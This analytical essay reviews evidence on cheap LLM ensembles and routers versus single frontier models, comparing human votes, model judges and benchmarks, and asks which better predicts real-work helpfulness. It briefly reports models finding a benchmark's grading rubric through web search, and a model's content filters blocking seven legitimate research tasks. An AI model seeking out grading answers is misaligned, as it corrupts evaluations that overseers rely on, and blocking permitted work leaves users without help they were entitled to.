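Human votes only partly support the claim that people have preferred cheaper ensembles to GPT-4. In January 2025, an ensemble ranked first in Chatbot Arena, ahead of every single model, but it could use the most expensive models on the site. The other well-known results are based on how long users spent chatting, on model judges, or on a rubric. None of them shows that people prefer a cheap ensemble to a GPT-4-class model that beats the ensemble on benchmarks.

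### Three small models taking turns

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, tested a very simple ensemble on a chat platform run by Chai Research. For each reply, their system, Blended, picks one of three chat models at random: Pygmalion 6B, a Chai model of the same size, or Vicuna 13B. The chosen model sees the whole conversation so far, so the other models' earlier replies influence what it writes.

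The researchers assigned separate groups of new users to Blended, one of the three models alone, or OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and followed them for 30 days. They measured retention (the share of a group using the platform on a given day) and engagement (the average time users spent on the platform). Each small model alone had lower engagement than GPT-3.5, but Blended beat GPT-3.5 on both measures.

Lu and colleagues did not test GPT-4. Their paper's subtitle calls Blended an alternative to a "Trillion-Parameters LLM", which may make readers think of GPT-4, since it was rumoured at the time to have more than a trillion parameters. The largest model they tested had 175 billion.

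"Blending Is All You Need" reports that Blended uses 1.4 times as much computation as Pygmalion 6B, and GPT-3.5 uses 29.2 times as much, so Blended needs about 21 times less computation than GPT-3.5. These figures seem to be ratios of parameter counts, since 175 billion divided by 6 billion is 29.2. But each small model writes several drafts of a reply, and a reward model picks the one to send. If the ratios leave out the extra drafts, the saving is smaller, at about fivefold with four drafts per reply.

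The reward model may also have given Blended an advantage. Chai's method trains such models on signs of user engagement, which the experiment measured, and the paper describes no similar step for GPT-3.5. But this can't be the whole explanation, because each of Blended's three models had the same help and still lost to GPT-3.5 when used alone.

The paper gives the size of the experiment as 5,000 users per group in one place and at least 10,000 in another. If about 10% of users were still active on the day of the comparison, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about 1.2 percentage points with 5,000 users each and 0.8 with 10,000. The discrepancy would therefore matter only if Blended's lead in retention was very small.

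A bigger limitation is that nobody rated the answers or ran a benchmark. The study is decent evidence that people looking for entertainment spent more time with Blended than with GPT-3.5. It doesn't show that they would have chosen Blended's answers in a side-by-side comparison, or that Blended could help them with practical tasks such as filling in a tax form.

### Writing one answer from several drafts

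Blended uses one model per reply. In other ensembles, several models answer the same prompt, and one model then writes a final answer from their drafts, which is called *synthesis*.

*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), an early example of an ensemble, ran 11 open models on each prompt, used a small ranking model to compare their answers in pairs, and used another small model to combine the best three. ChatGPT, acting as the judge, ranked the combined answer in the top three of 12 in 69% of cases, compared with 53% for Vicuna's answer. GPT-4 was not one of the competitors. ChatGPT was also given a reference answer when judging, and it had written most of those reference answers itself.

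The better-known system is Mixture-of-Agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, describe a main version that uses six open models in three layers:

1. All six models answer the prompt independently.
2. Each of the six gets the prompt again, together with all six drafts. The instructions warn that some of the drafts may be biased or wrong, and ask for a single, more accurate and comprehensive answer.
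3. One model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, does the same with the six new drafts. The user sees only its answer.

The system therefore writes 13 answers for every prompt. A lighter version, MoA-Lite, skips the middle layer and has a smaller Qwen model write the final answer, so it writes seven answers per prompt. Another version has GPT-4o write the final answer.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
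|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Agents, final answer by GPT-4o | 65.7% | 78.7% | 9.40 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, open models only | 65.1% | 59.8% | 9.25 |
| MoA-Lite | 59.3% | 57.0% | 9.18 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 51.3% | 9.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 46.1% | 9.31 |
| WizardLM 8x22B (one of the six) | 51.3% | 62.3% | 8.78 |

The ensemble of open models had a win rate of 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. Both are win rates against an older GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge never compared the ensemble's answers with GPT-4o's. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judge's verdicts, the ensemble would win about 58% of direct comparisons with GPT-4o. Without the correction for answer length, the ensemble's win rate was lower than that of WizardLM, one of its own members. On MT-Bench, the ensemble scored slightly below GPT-4 Turbo, although the difference is within the noise.

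No person judged any of these answers. AlpacaEval and MT-Bench both use model judges, and LMSYS put the cost at about $10 for each system tested. FLASK, which scores 12 separate skills, also uses a model judge. On FLASK, Mixture-of-Agents scored higher than GPT-4o on skills including correctness, factuality and completeness, but its answers were slightly wordier, and some model judges give wordier answers higher scores.

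Wang and colleagues defend the AlpacaEval score by citing the benchmark's close correlation with human votes. But that correlation shows only that the judge usually ranks ordinary models correctly, which is weaker evidence about an unusual system like Mixture-of-Agents that rewrites other models' answers. People might well have preferred Mixture-of-Agents to GPT-4o, but the study didn't collect human preferences between the two.

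The saving is also smaller than "cheaper" suggests. At May 2024 prices, MoA-Lite cost about the same as GPT-4o and less than half as much as GPT-4 Turbo. The full version, which scored 65.1%, writes nearly twice as many answers as MoA-Lite, so it must have cost more than GPT-4o, which scored 57.5%. All the researchers work with Together AI, which sells access to open models, and they used its prices for those models.

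The ensemble is also slower to start answering, because the user can't see the first word until the earlier layers have finished. A single model can start showing its answer almost immediately.

### OpenPipe's "1/25th the cost"

OpenPipe, a company that helps developers train small models, made the most striking price claim. On 20 June 2024, Kyle Corbitt and Saumya Gandhi published a post on its blog called "OpenPipe Mixture of Agents: Outperform GPT-4 at 1/25th the Cost". Plushcap's *OpenPipe Mixture of Agents*, a catalogue entry for the post, attributes the saving in the title to the ensemble. That can't be right, because OpenPipe's ensemble consists of repeated calls to GPT-4.

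According to OpenPipe's documentation, *Mixture of Agents*, GPT-4 writes three varied drafts, criticises them, then writes a final answer based on the drafts and the criticism. Customers can use GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o instead, but the same model does every step. The process uses three to four times as many tokens as asking the model once, and OpenPipe warns that it costs more and takes longer.

The saving comes from using a small model trained on the ensemble's answers. According to *OpenPipe Introduces a New Family of ‘Mixture of Agents’ MoA Models* (2024), a short summary of the announcement, a trained Llama 3 8B is 25 times cheaper than GPT-4 and three times faster. A developer pays for the expensive answers once, as training data, then uses the small model for everyday requests.

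Suppose a developer has the ensemble answer 10,000 prompts to create training data for the small model, at four times the price of a GPT-4 answer. That costs as much as 40,000 GPT-4 answers. Each later request to the small model saves 96% of the GPT-4 price, so the developer breaks even after about 42,000 requests, ignoring the cost of the training itself. This could be an excellent deal for a company with one repetitive task, but the savings come from using a single small model, and the ensemble that produced its training data is more expensive than GPT-4.

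People probably checked some of the ensemble's answers, since the summary mentions "human validation" and a 9% margin over GPT-4 Turbo after an adjustment for human preferences. But it doesn't explain the adjustment or give the number of people or comparisons. The summary also reports that the ensemble outperformed GPT-4 on 59.5% of tasks and scored 84.8 on Arena-Hard and 68.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks scored by model judges.

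The human judgements may have been used to correct a model judge's verdicts. If there were no ties, winning 59.5% of tasks means a lead of 19 points, so a corrected lead of 9 would be about half as large. But the two figures may come from different comparisons. Either way, people were evaluating a more expensive way of using GPT-4, so their verdicts aren't evidence about cheap models.

### A router in first place

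The clearest evidence from human votes concerns a *router*, an ensemble that sends each prompt to the model predicted to do best. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), from the Berkeley group behind Chatbot Arena, describe this router in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*.

A single score per model hides specialised strengths. Requests about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts, so a model could be by far the best at SQL and gain little in the ranking. A separate SQL leaderboard would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which would require the site to collect around a million votes in total.

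Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicts a separate ranking of 130 chat models for every prompt. The researchers replaced the final part of small language models (135 million to 7 billion parameters), which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score for each chat model. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the chance that one model beats the other on that prompt.

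The researchers trained the small models on up to 1.5 million votes. The versions used for routing also learned from ties and "both are bad" votes. These versions give an imaginary bad model a score of zero, so a "both are bad" vote is more likely when both scores are low.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard predicted votes much better than the ordinary leaderboard did. On 41,507 votes held back from training, the ordinary leaderboard was somewhat better than a coin toss, and the best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times that margin.

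These predictions are easy to turn into a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. From 19 to 27 January 2025, the researchers entered four routers in Chatbot Arena, each choosing among the same 34 models. Voters saw the routers' answers anonymously, as with any other model. The routers sent many mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Google's Gemini-exp-1206.

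All four routers were rated above Gemini-exp-1206, the best single model in the pool, which had a rating of 1364. The best router, built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 1389, and a 25-point lead should win it about 54% of the votes against Gemini. When each system was judged by its rating in its own worst category of prompts, the best router led the best single model by 51 points, equivalent to about 57% of the votes.

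Some of the 25 points may be luck. The four routers had 8,616 comparisons in total. If they shared these equally, each rating had a margin of error of about 15 points, and the best of four equally good routers would score about 8 points too high on average. The winner also beat routers built on larger models, which the researchers couldn't explain. But all four rated above Gemini, so the general result doesn't depend on one lucky score.

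These routers had no spending limit and always chose the model they predicted would win. But they used only one chat model per prompt, plus a small model to choose it, so they avoided the repeated calls that make synthesis expensive.

### Routing on a budget

Frick and colleagues also tested a router with a limit on its average cost. It estimates each model's cost per answer from its price and the usual length of its answers, then finds the mix of models with the highest expected win rate within the budget, which sometimes means choosing between models at random.

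Suppose the budget is 4 cents per prompt. For one prompt, the router predicts that a 10-cent model would win 70% of votes, a 4-cent model 58% and a 1-cent model 55%. If it uses the 10-cent model a third of the time and the 1-cent model otherwise, it spends 4 cents on average and wins a predicted 60% of votes, compared with 58% if it always chose the 4-cent model. On another prompt, the 4-cent model might be stronger, and the router would choose it every time.

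The test in Chatbot Arena used a pool of seven models, including GPT-4o, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cheaper options such as Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers tested the router with five spending limits and with no limit. They report that it achieved a substantially better trade-off between rating and cost than the single models, both overall and for creative writing. They plot the results without stating the ratings or the number of votes, so we can't tell exactly how much cheaper the router was than GPT-4o at the same rating.

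This result is the closest of these to the popular claim, since people voted, GPT-4o was in the pool, and the router was meant to save money. But the router also did well on a test, which doesn't fit the idea that an ensemble wins votes and loses on tests. On LiveBench, a benchmark of about 1,000 questions with objective answers, its 7-billion-parameter version scored 59.3, higher than any single model in its pool. With a spending limit, it scored about as well as the best model within the budget, or better.

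The main reservation is that Chatbot Arena supplied both the training data and the test. A router trained on Arena votes learns what Arena's voters like, including any preference for long or heavily formatted answers. The LiveBench result suggests that the router also learned something about ability, although that test used a smaller pool of models.

### Fusion and the DRACO benchmark

Unusually, a more recent cheap ensemble did well on a benchmark, but nobody asked people to vote on its answers. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, launched a synthesis system called Fusion in 2026. Several models research a question in parallel, using web search. A judge model reads their answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other and what they have missed. In a separate call, a model then uses this analysis to write the final answer.

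OpenRouter tested Fusion on DRACO, Perplexity AI's set of 100 research tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance. Each task has a rubric of about 39 weighted criteria, roughly half of them about factual accuracy. Some criteria have negative weights, so an answer loses points for errors such as dangerous medical advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer three times.

*Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) gave the first results on 29 May. In June, Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* reported new results with some newer models. The "budget panel" in both consisted of Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

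| System | May score | June score |
|---|---|---|
| Budget panel | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus (4.7 in May, 4.8 in June) | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.6% | 60.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.0% | 43.1% |

In June, the budget panel beat GPT-5.5 and came within a point of Claude Fable 5 at about half the cost. But Claude Opus 4.8, an expensive model, wrote the panel's final answers. When Opus combined answers from two copies of itself instead, it scored 65.5%, slightly more than the budget panel, so it's unclear how much the cheap models contributed. The May result is better evidence for cheap ensembles, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the final answers and the panel still beat GPT-5.5.

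The scores of the individual models are less reassuring. DeepSeek rose by about 20 points between May and June and Kimi by 26, although their names hadn't changed. Thomas calls DeepSeek's June score surprising but doesn't explain the rise. The panel's lead over its best member shrank from 22 points in May to 4 in June, when DeepSeek alone was level with GPT-5.5. A customer who mainly wanted to save money could have used DeepSeek by itself, which must cost less than a panel that includes it.

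The comparison with Fable is also too close to call. Fable's content filters blocked seven of the 100 tasks, and Thomas left those out of its average. Its score on all 100 could be from 60.7% to 67.7%, depending on how it would have done on those seven. The posts give no margins of error, but if scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, each average is uncertain by about 4 points.

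Some models had found the grading rubric while searching the web, so OpenRouter blocked the pages that contained it and says all the June results came after that. It also acknowledges that DRACO contains no long projects, which it considers Fable's strength, and that Fusion doesn't replace a coding model. A Fusion answer often takes two to three times as long as an ordinary one.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of OpenRouter's scores. The developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, built a similar system and discussed the scores in *Beyond One Model* (2026). They call the scores evidence for the general idea, but state that the numbers come from OpenRouter, not from their own tests.

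### How much rests on human judgement?

| System | Who judged | Compared with | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | Nobody (the test tracked behaviour) | GPT-3.5 | Higher engagement and retention | About a twentieth of the computation |
| LLM-Blender | ChatGPT | 11 open models | In the top three in 69% of cases | All 11 models run on every prompt |
| Mixture-of-Agents | Model judge | GPT-4o | 65.1% against 57.5% | More than GPT-4o |
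| MoA-Lite | Model judge | GPT-4o | 59.3% against 57.5% | About the same as GPT-4o |
| OpenPipe's ensemble | Model judges, plus a human check of unstated size | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | Better on 59.5% of tasks | Three to four times the tokens |
| Router without a limit | Arena voters | Gemini-exp-1206 | 25 points higher | No limit |
| Router with a limit | Arena voters | Seven models, including GPT-4o | Better ratings for the money | Six settings, five of them capped |
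| Fusion's budget panel (June) | Model judge with a rubric | GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 | 64.7% against 60.0% and 65.3% | About half of Fable's |

Very little of the popular claim is based on human judgement. Only the two router tests clearly asked people to choose between an ensemble's answers and a rival's. Only one of those tests has a published vote count, of 8,616 comparisons, and it set no spending limit. The other half of the claim, that GPT-4 wins on benchmarks, has even less support. Blended's developers ran no benchmark, and the router that won the votes also beat the single models on LiveBench.

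## Why can a cheaper ensemble win the vote and lose the benchmark?

A cheap ensemble could beat an expensive model in a vote and still score lower on a benchmark, mainly because votes and benchmark scores are usually based on different prompts and criteria. No published study clearly shows one ensemble doing both, but researchers have tested several of the possible causes separately.

### Everyday prompts outnumber hard ones

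Suppose an ensemble of cheap models faces one large model in an arena, and no voter ever makes a mistake. Everyday prompts, such as requests for emails and recipes, make up 80% of the votes, and the ensemble wins 55% of them. Hard problems make up the other 20%, and the ensemble wins 40% of those. Its overall win rate is

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 40% = 52%

which is a lead of about 14 rating points.

On a benchmark made only of hard problems, the ensemble would lose, possibly by a lot. For example, the large model might solve 70% of the hard problems and the ensemble 50%. If their errors are independent, only the ensemble is right on 15% of the problems and only the large model on 35%. On the remaining half, both are right or both are wrong, and voters split evenly. This gives the ensemble 15% + 25% = 40% of the votes on hard problems. It would be 20 points behind on the benchmark but still ahead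 in the arena overall, as long as hard problems made up less than a third of the votes.

The arithmetic is certain, but nobody has shown that it explains a real ensemble's results. That would require separate vote counts for easy and hard prompts. OpenRouter's May 2026 test of Fusion, its synthesis system, provides a small example of the same effect. Thomas compared a panel of two leading models with a panel that also included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two panels scored almost the same overall, at 66.0% and 65.9%, but the larger panel was 2.4 points better on academic tasks and 2.7 points worse on general knowledge. A test with more academic tasks would have put the larger panel ahead. With only about ten tasks per field, though, these differences could be due to chance.

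### When both answers are correct

Good models nearly always get the content right on easy prompts, so a more capable model has little room to do better (a ceiling effect). Suppose the large model answers 98% of everyday prompts correctly and the ensemble 96%. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on about 6% of prompts. On the other 94%, voters have to choose by things like tone, length or layout. If they prefer the ensemble's style on 56% of those prompts, it wins about 55% of everyday votes despite being slightly less accurate.

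Voters who choose the clearer of two correct answers aren't necessarily biased, since the clearer answer is usually the better one. Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of Arena battles provides some evidence that voters do choose this way, because differences in accuracy affected votes much less when both answers were already fairly accurate.

The ensemble can win the vote even if voters make no mistakes, though real voters do make them. Raters missed many errors in answers from the small models that copied ChatGPT's style, and they might also miss errors in an ensemble's polished answers.

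### Choosing a model for each prompt

A router can beat every model it uses, but only if the models have different strengths and the prompt shows which one to use. Suppose model A answers 90% of mathematics questions and 60% of law questions correctly, and model B does the reverse. On an equal mix, each scores 75% alone, while a router that sends mathematics to A and law to B scores 90%. But if both models score 75% in each subject and the prompts don't indicate which model will be wrong, the router can't be expected to beat 75%.

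Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that the second situation is common among leading models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best of 15 models scored 85.0%, while at least one model was right on 97.0% of questions. On a mix of easier tests, the figures were 92.3% and 96.7%. Chen then built four routers for the easier mix. The best router beat the best single model by half a percentage point, a difference well within chance. Two did worse than that model. The fourth was GPT-5 mini, which had a summary of each model's strengths and sent every prompt to the same model.

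These results may understate how well routers can perform in general, because Chen trained and tested the routers on only 480 questions. The router that came first in Chatbot Arena had learned from up to 1.5 million votes, and it also beat single models on LiveBench. *Beyond GPT-5* (2025) describes another router, Avengers-Pro, that scored higher on benchmarks than any individual model at the same cost. It reached 90% of GPT-5's performance (on its medium setting) for 63% less money.

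Routing may also improve votes more easily than test scores. Requests for poems are easy to recognize, and voters may consistently prefer one model's poems. Predicting which of two strong models will make a mistake on a particular proof is much harder. This would help explain why a router did better in an arena than on a benchmark, but testing it would require votes and test scores for the same router with the same pool of models.

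### Merging several drafts

Synthesis helps most when a good answer has many parts. Suppose the ideal answer to a research question contains ten key points. Two drafts from cheap models cover six each, and an expensive model's answer covers seven. If the cheap drafts' omissions are independent, the drafts share 3.6 points on average, so a merged answer that keeps everything covers 8.4, more than the expensive model's answer.

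Synthesis has no such advantage on multiple-choice questions. If the drafts disagree, the model writing the final answer has to pick one, and it may pick the wrong one. Synthesis can therefore win votes and do well on tests with long rubrics without improving scores much on tests with one right answer per question.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points on the DRACO research tasks by merging two of its own answers and 8.8 points by merging its own answer with one from GPT-5.5. About three quarters of Fusion's gain therefore came without a second model. Thomas concludes that a meaningful part of Fusion's advantage comes from synthesis itself. However, two copies of Opus can also run more searches than one, and Thomas suspects that the test's limit on tool use held Opus back, so some of the 6.7 points may come from the extra research.

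A merged answer also isn't always more complete than the drafts. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that just one model had contributed. At that rate, the merged answer in the example would keep the 3.6 shared points but only 1.2 of the others, and the total of 4.8 is lower than for either draft. To match the expensive model, it would have to keep about 71% of the points that appear in only one draft.

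Groups of models that discuss a question can lose information in the same way. Azhar and Warren describe an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to make a decision, but only one or a few of them had the decisive facts. Most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs, though Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Fusion may lose less than a simple blend, because a judge model lists each draft's unique insights before the final answer is written.

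Merging can also make answers longer, and longer answers tend to win votes whether or not the extra text is useful. The AlpacaEval results for Mixture-of-Agents suggest how large this effect can be, at least with a model judge. When GPT-4o wrote the ensemble's final answers, the ensemble's win rate was 27 points above GPT-4o's own. Correcting for length cut that lead to 8 points, so length seems to explain most of it. When an open Qwen model wrote the final answers, the ensemble led GPT-4o by about 8 points with or without the correction, which suggests that length had almost no effect on the lead.

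### Changing models during a conversation

Blended, which picks one of three small chat models at random for each reply, kept users engaged for longer than GPT-3.5 did, although none of the three did so alone. On a benchmark of separate questions, its expected score would be the average of the three models' scores, so it could not be expected to beat the best of them.

Each reply comes from only one of those three models, so the advantage has to come from how the replies combine over a conversation. Users may enjoy the variety, or each model may write better replies when the conversation includes the others' replies. Alternating between three writing styles of a single model could test the first idea, because it would provide variety without a second model.

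However, variety doesn't explain arena votes well, because most of the early votes in Chatbot Arena came after a single exchange. A user who reads only one reply from the ensemble can't notice that the next would have come from a different model.

### Several models, or one model several times?

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that combining answers from several models often doesn't beat combining repeated samples from one. This counts against the idea that an ensemble works because its members have different strengths. The study used the same six open models as the original Mixture-of-Agents study and had one model merge six drafts. The system's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 59.1% with one draft from each model and 65.7% with six drafts from the strongest model, WizardLM.

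They then tried three small models, specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics, on tests with answer keys. In CRUX, models work out the inputs or outputs of short Python functions, and MATH consists of competition problems. In the last two columns of the table, the same general-purpose model merges the drafts.

| Test | Best single model | Best of 13 mixtures | Six drafts from the best model |
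|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (corrected version) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

On CRUX and MATH, even the best mixture scored lower than one of its members. On AlpacaEval, the six-model mixture beat its best member, WizardLM, by 6 points. This is the closest published evidence that a technique can raise preference scores while lowering benchmark scores. But a model judged the preferences, and the two experiments used different models.

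The comparison also favours repeated sampling, because Li and colleagues knew in advance which specialist was best for each test. When they pooled the three tests and sampled only the model with the best average, two of the 13 mixtures scored higher, but by less than half a point.

Weak members can make an ensemble less accurate than its best member, even when the members' errors are independent. If three models are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But if their accuracies are 90%, 70% and 70%, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time, less often than the best model alone. Chen tried all 455 trios of the 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on the easier tests.

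Combining different models helps when they are about equally accurate. Chen compared three drafts from different models of similar accuracy with three from the best single model, and found that the different models did better by 2.7 points on average. The advantage fell to 2 points on a set of mathematics problems, where it could have been due to chance. Errors were much more strongly correlated between repeated samples from one model (0.80) than between different models (0.42).

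Some newer results are more favourable to mixing. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the best team is the one whose members make up for one another's weaknesses and those of the model that writes the final answer, which isn't necessarily the most accurate or the most diverse team. They gave eight models five prompts each, then used 400 questions with known answers to choose five of the 40 combinations. The table compares their main method with using all five prompts on the most accurate model.

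| Test | Five prompts, one model | Complementary team |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (multiple choice) | 34.9% | 65.4% |
| CLadder (causal reasoning) | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.2% | 73.8% |

The gain in mathematics is large, but the other two are small. Zhang and colleagues found that drafts from a single model tended to be all correct or all wrong, which gave the final model few chances to correct a mistake. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning to save money, which may have made the mathematics result unusual. Choosing the team took 16,000 calls to the model that wrote the final answers, so the method isn't cheap to set up.

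Majority votes benefit less from careful selection. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of 359 multiple-choice bioengineering questions, reports 92.5% for the best five-model vote and 90.0% for the best single model. The vote's score is an upper limit because the researchers picked the five models using the same questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), ensembles chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable ensembles on all ten benchmarks, but sometimes only because they answered less often. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer correct ones.

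### The efficient-market argument

There is also an economic reason to expect cheap ensembles to lose on benchmarks. If combining cheap models easily beat expensive ones, anyone could sell the combination at a lower price and make a profit until prices adjusted. Roth (2026), in *The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis*, proposes that simple ensembles should therefore do little better than the best single model at the same cost per question. Roth then works out what this would mean for the models:

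- If voting gains little, the models' mistakes must be concentrated on a small share of questions, many of them hard for all the models.
- If routing gains little, no model can have a large advantage on a common and recognisable type of question.
- If choosing among answers with a reliable checker gains little, the models must fail on nearly the same questions.

For example, suppose the best model is right on 90% of questions, and a perfect checker that chooses among several models' answers raises this to only 91%. Then all the other models must also be wrong on nine out of ten of the questions the best model gets wrong.

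Roth compared this theory with quarterly snapshots of commercial models' results on MMLU. Ensembles offered only small gains, errors were strongly concentrated, the models found many of the same questions hard, and they specialised little. These results fit the theory, but MMLU is a weak test of it because leading models already do very well on it, and errors in its answer key mean that good models are marked wrong on the same questions.

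Shared failures also don't prove that the models have the same hidden flaws. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) measured agreement between models on 27,842 questions. Median agreement was 0.498 after adjusting for chance, but the median correlation was about zero after accounting for question difficulty. The reason for shared failures hardly matters to someone using an ensemble, because voting can't help on a question that every model gets wrong.

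Ensembles could gain more on other tests. On 330 competition mathematics problems, Chen found that the best of 67 models scored 83.6%, while at least one model was right on 94.8%. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models was right every time, partly because some could guess. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. But running dozens of models would cost far more than running one, and choosing the right answer would still require a reliable checker.

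In programming, tests can serve as that checker. *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* describes how a reseller could combine GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek v3.2 to fix software bugs, with profit margins of up to 40%. This is good evidence against the hypothesis for tasks where answers are easy to check. But competition between resellers would push prices down, so these margins may not last.

The hypothesis compares systems at the same cost, so it doesn't rule out a cheap ensemble beating an expensive model that is poor value. On DRACO in June, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro alone matched GPT-5.5. Roth's evidence also concerns accuracy rather than votes, so even if the hypothesis holds for benchmarks, an ensemble could win votes through its manner or its strength on everyday prompts.

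### An experiment to separate the explanations

It is well established that length and manner affect votes and that weak members can harm an ensemble. There is good evidence that synthesis raises scores on rubrics and from model judges, but little evidence from human votes. The prompt-mix explanation is sound in principle but untested on a real ensemble. The variety explanation has the least support, because it rests mainly on one company's engagement data.

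A direct test would start with an ensemble that beats a larger model in an arena and loses to it on a benchmark. Researchers could then change one thing at a time and see what happens to the ensemble's lead in the votes:

| Change | Likely cause if the lead shrinks |
|---|---|
| Ask people to vote on the benchmark's own questions | Prompt mix |
| Tell voters which answers are correct | Missed errors |
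| Edit both answers to the same length and layout | Style |
| Replace the different models with repeated samples of one | Diversity |
| Use the same model throughout each conversation | Variety |

The first two changes work best together. If the ensemble loses the vote on benchmark questions even when voters have no answer key, voters can evidently recognise the better answers, and the arena's easier prompts probably explain the ensemble's lead there. If the ensemble wins without the key but loses once voters have it, voters were missing its errors.

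Excluding ties, about 4,900 votes would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50%, but about 200 votes on hard problems would be enough to do the same for a 40% win rate.

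## Do votes or benchmarks better predict whether a model helps with real work?

Benchmark scores seem to predict better than votes whether a model helps with real work, at least for difficult work, but there is little evidence and neither method predicts it well. Few researchers have compared either one with how well people do when they use a model, such as how quickly they finish a task or whether they choose the right medical care. Most of them looked at benchmarks, and hardly any looked at votes.

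Benchmarks and votes might fail to predict whether a model helps with real work for different reasons. A benchmark may not test everything the job requires, and a person choosing between two answers can't yet know how the work will turn out. The result also depends on the user, who has to give the model the right information and then make good use of its reply.

### Seven models and 243 programmers

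*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmarks, preferences and productivity in one experiment. In it, 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. One group worked without AI. Each of the others had one of seven models, either in a chat window or as autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types. The table groups the models by type, from the lowest benchmark scores to the highest. Programmers without AI took 400 seconds per task on average.

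| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| Code Llama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds | – | – | 6.9 |

Models with higher benchmark scores tended to save more time, but not in proportion. The chat version of Code Llama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version on HumanEval, and programmers using it were 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than Code Llama 34B, but its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's users were no faster than GPT-3.5's. None of the models significantly changed how many tasks people completed.

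Preferences predicted whether a model helped programmers less well than benchmarks did. Programmers accepted the fewest suggestions from Code Llama 34B and rated it the least helpful, although it saved them about a minute per task. Many complained that its suggestions didn't reflect the rest of their code, and its chat replies took about 10 seconds to arrive, twice as long as the other models' replies.

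Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance, but this conclusion depends on one unpopular model, which is weak evidence. GPT-3.5 had both the highest acceptance rate and the largest time saving, which is consistent with a correlation. Each group also had only about 25 to 39 people. Participants didn't compare two models side by side, so accepting a suggestion is only roughly equivalent to an arena vote.

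The suggestions people kept matched the time savings better than the ones they first accepted. The researchers checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later, and those from GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 34B lasted longer than those from Code Llama 7B.

The effect also varied by type of task. Working with a model reduced the time spent on data manipulation by about 26% but increased it by about 11% on algorithmic problems, which came from the HumanEval benchmark. These differences are only suggestive, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will help most with the kind of problem developers test it on.

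### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code and gets credit if the project's tests pass. In practice, a maintainer would read the change and decide whether to add it.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by AI, of which 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether AI or a person had written each change.

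METR's figures imply that the maintainers would have accepted about 37% of the AI changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for this baseline, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass.

Changes were rejected for three main reasons. Some didn't properly fix the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions.

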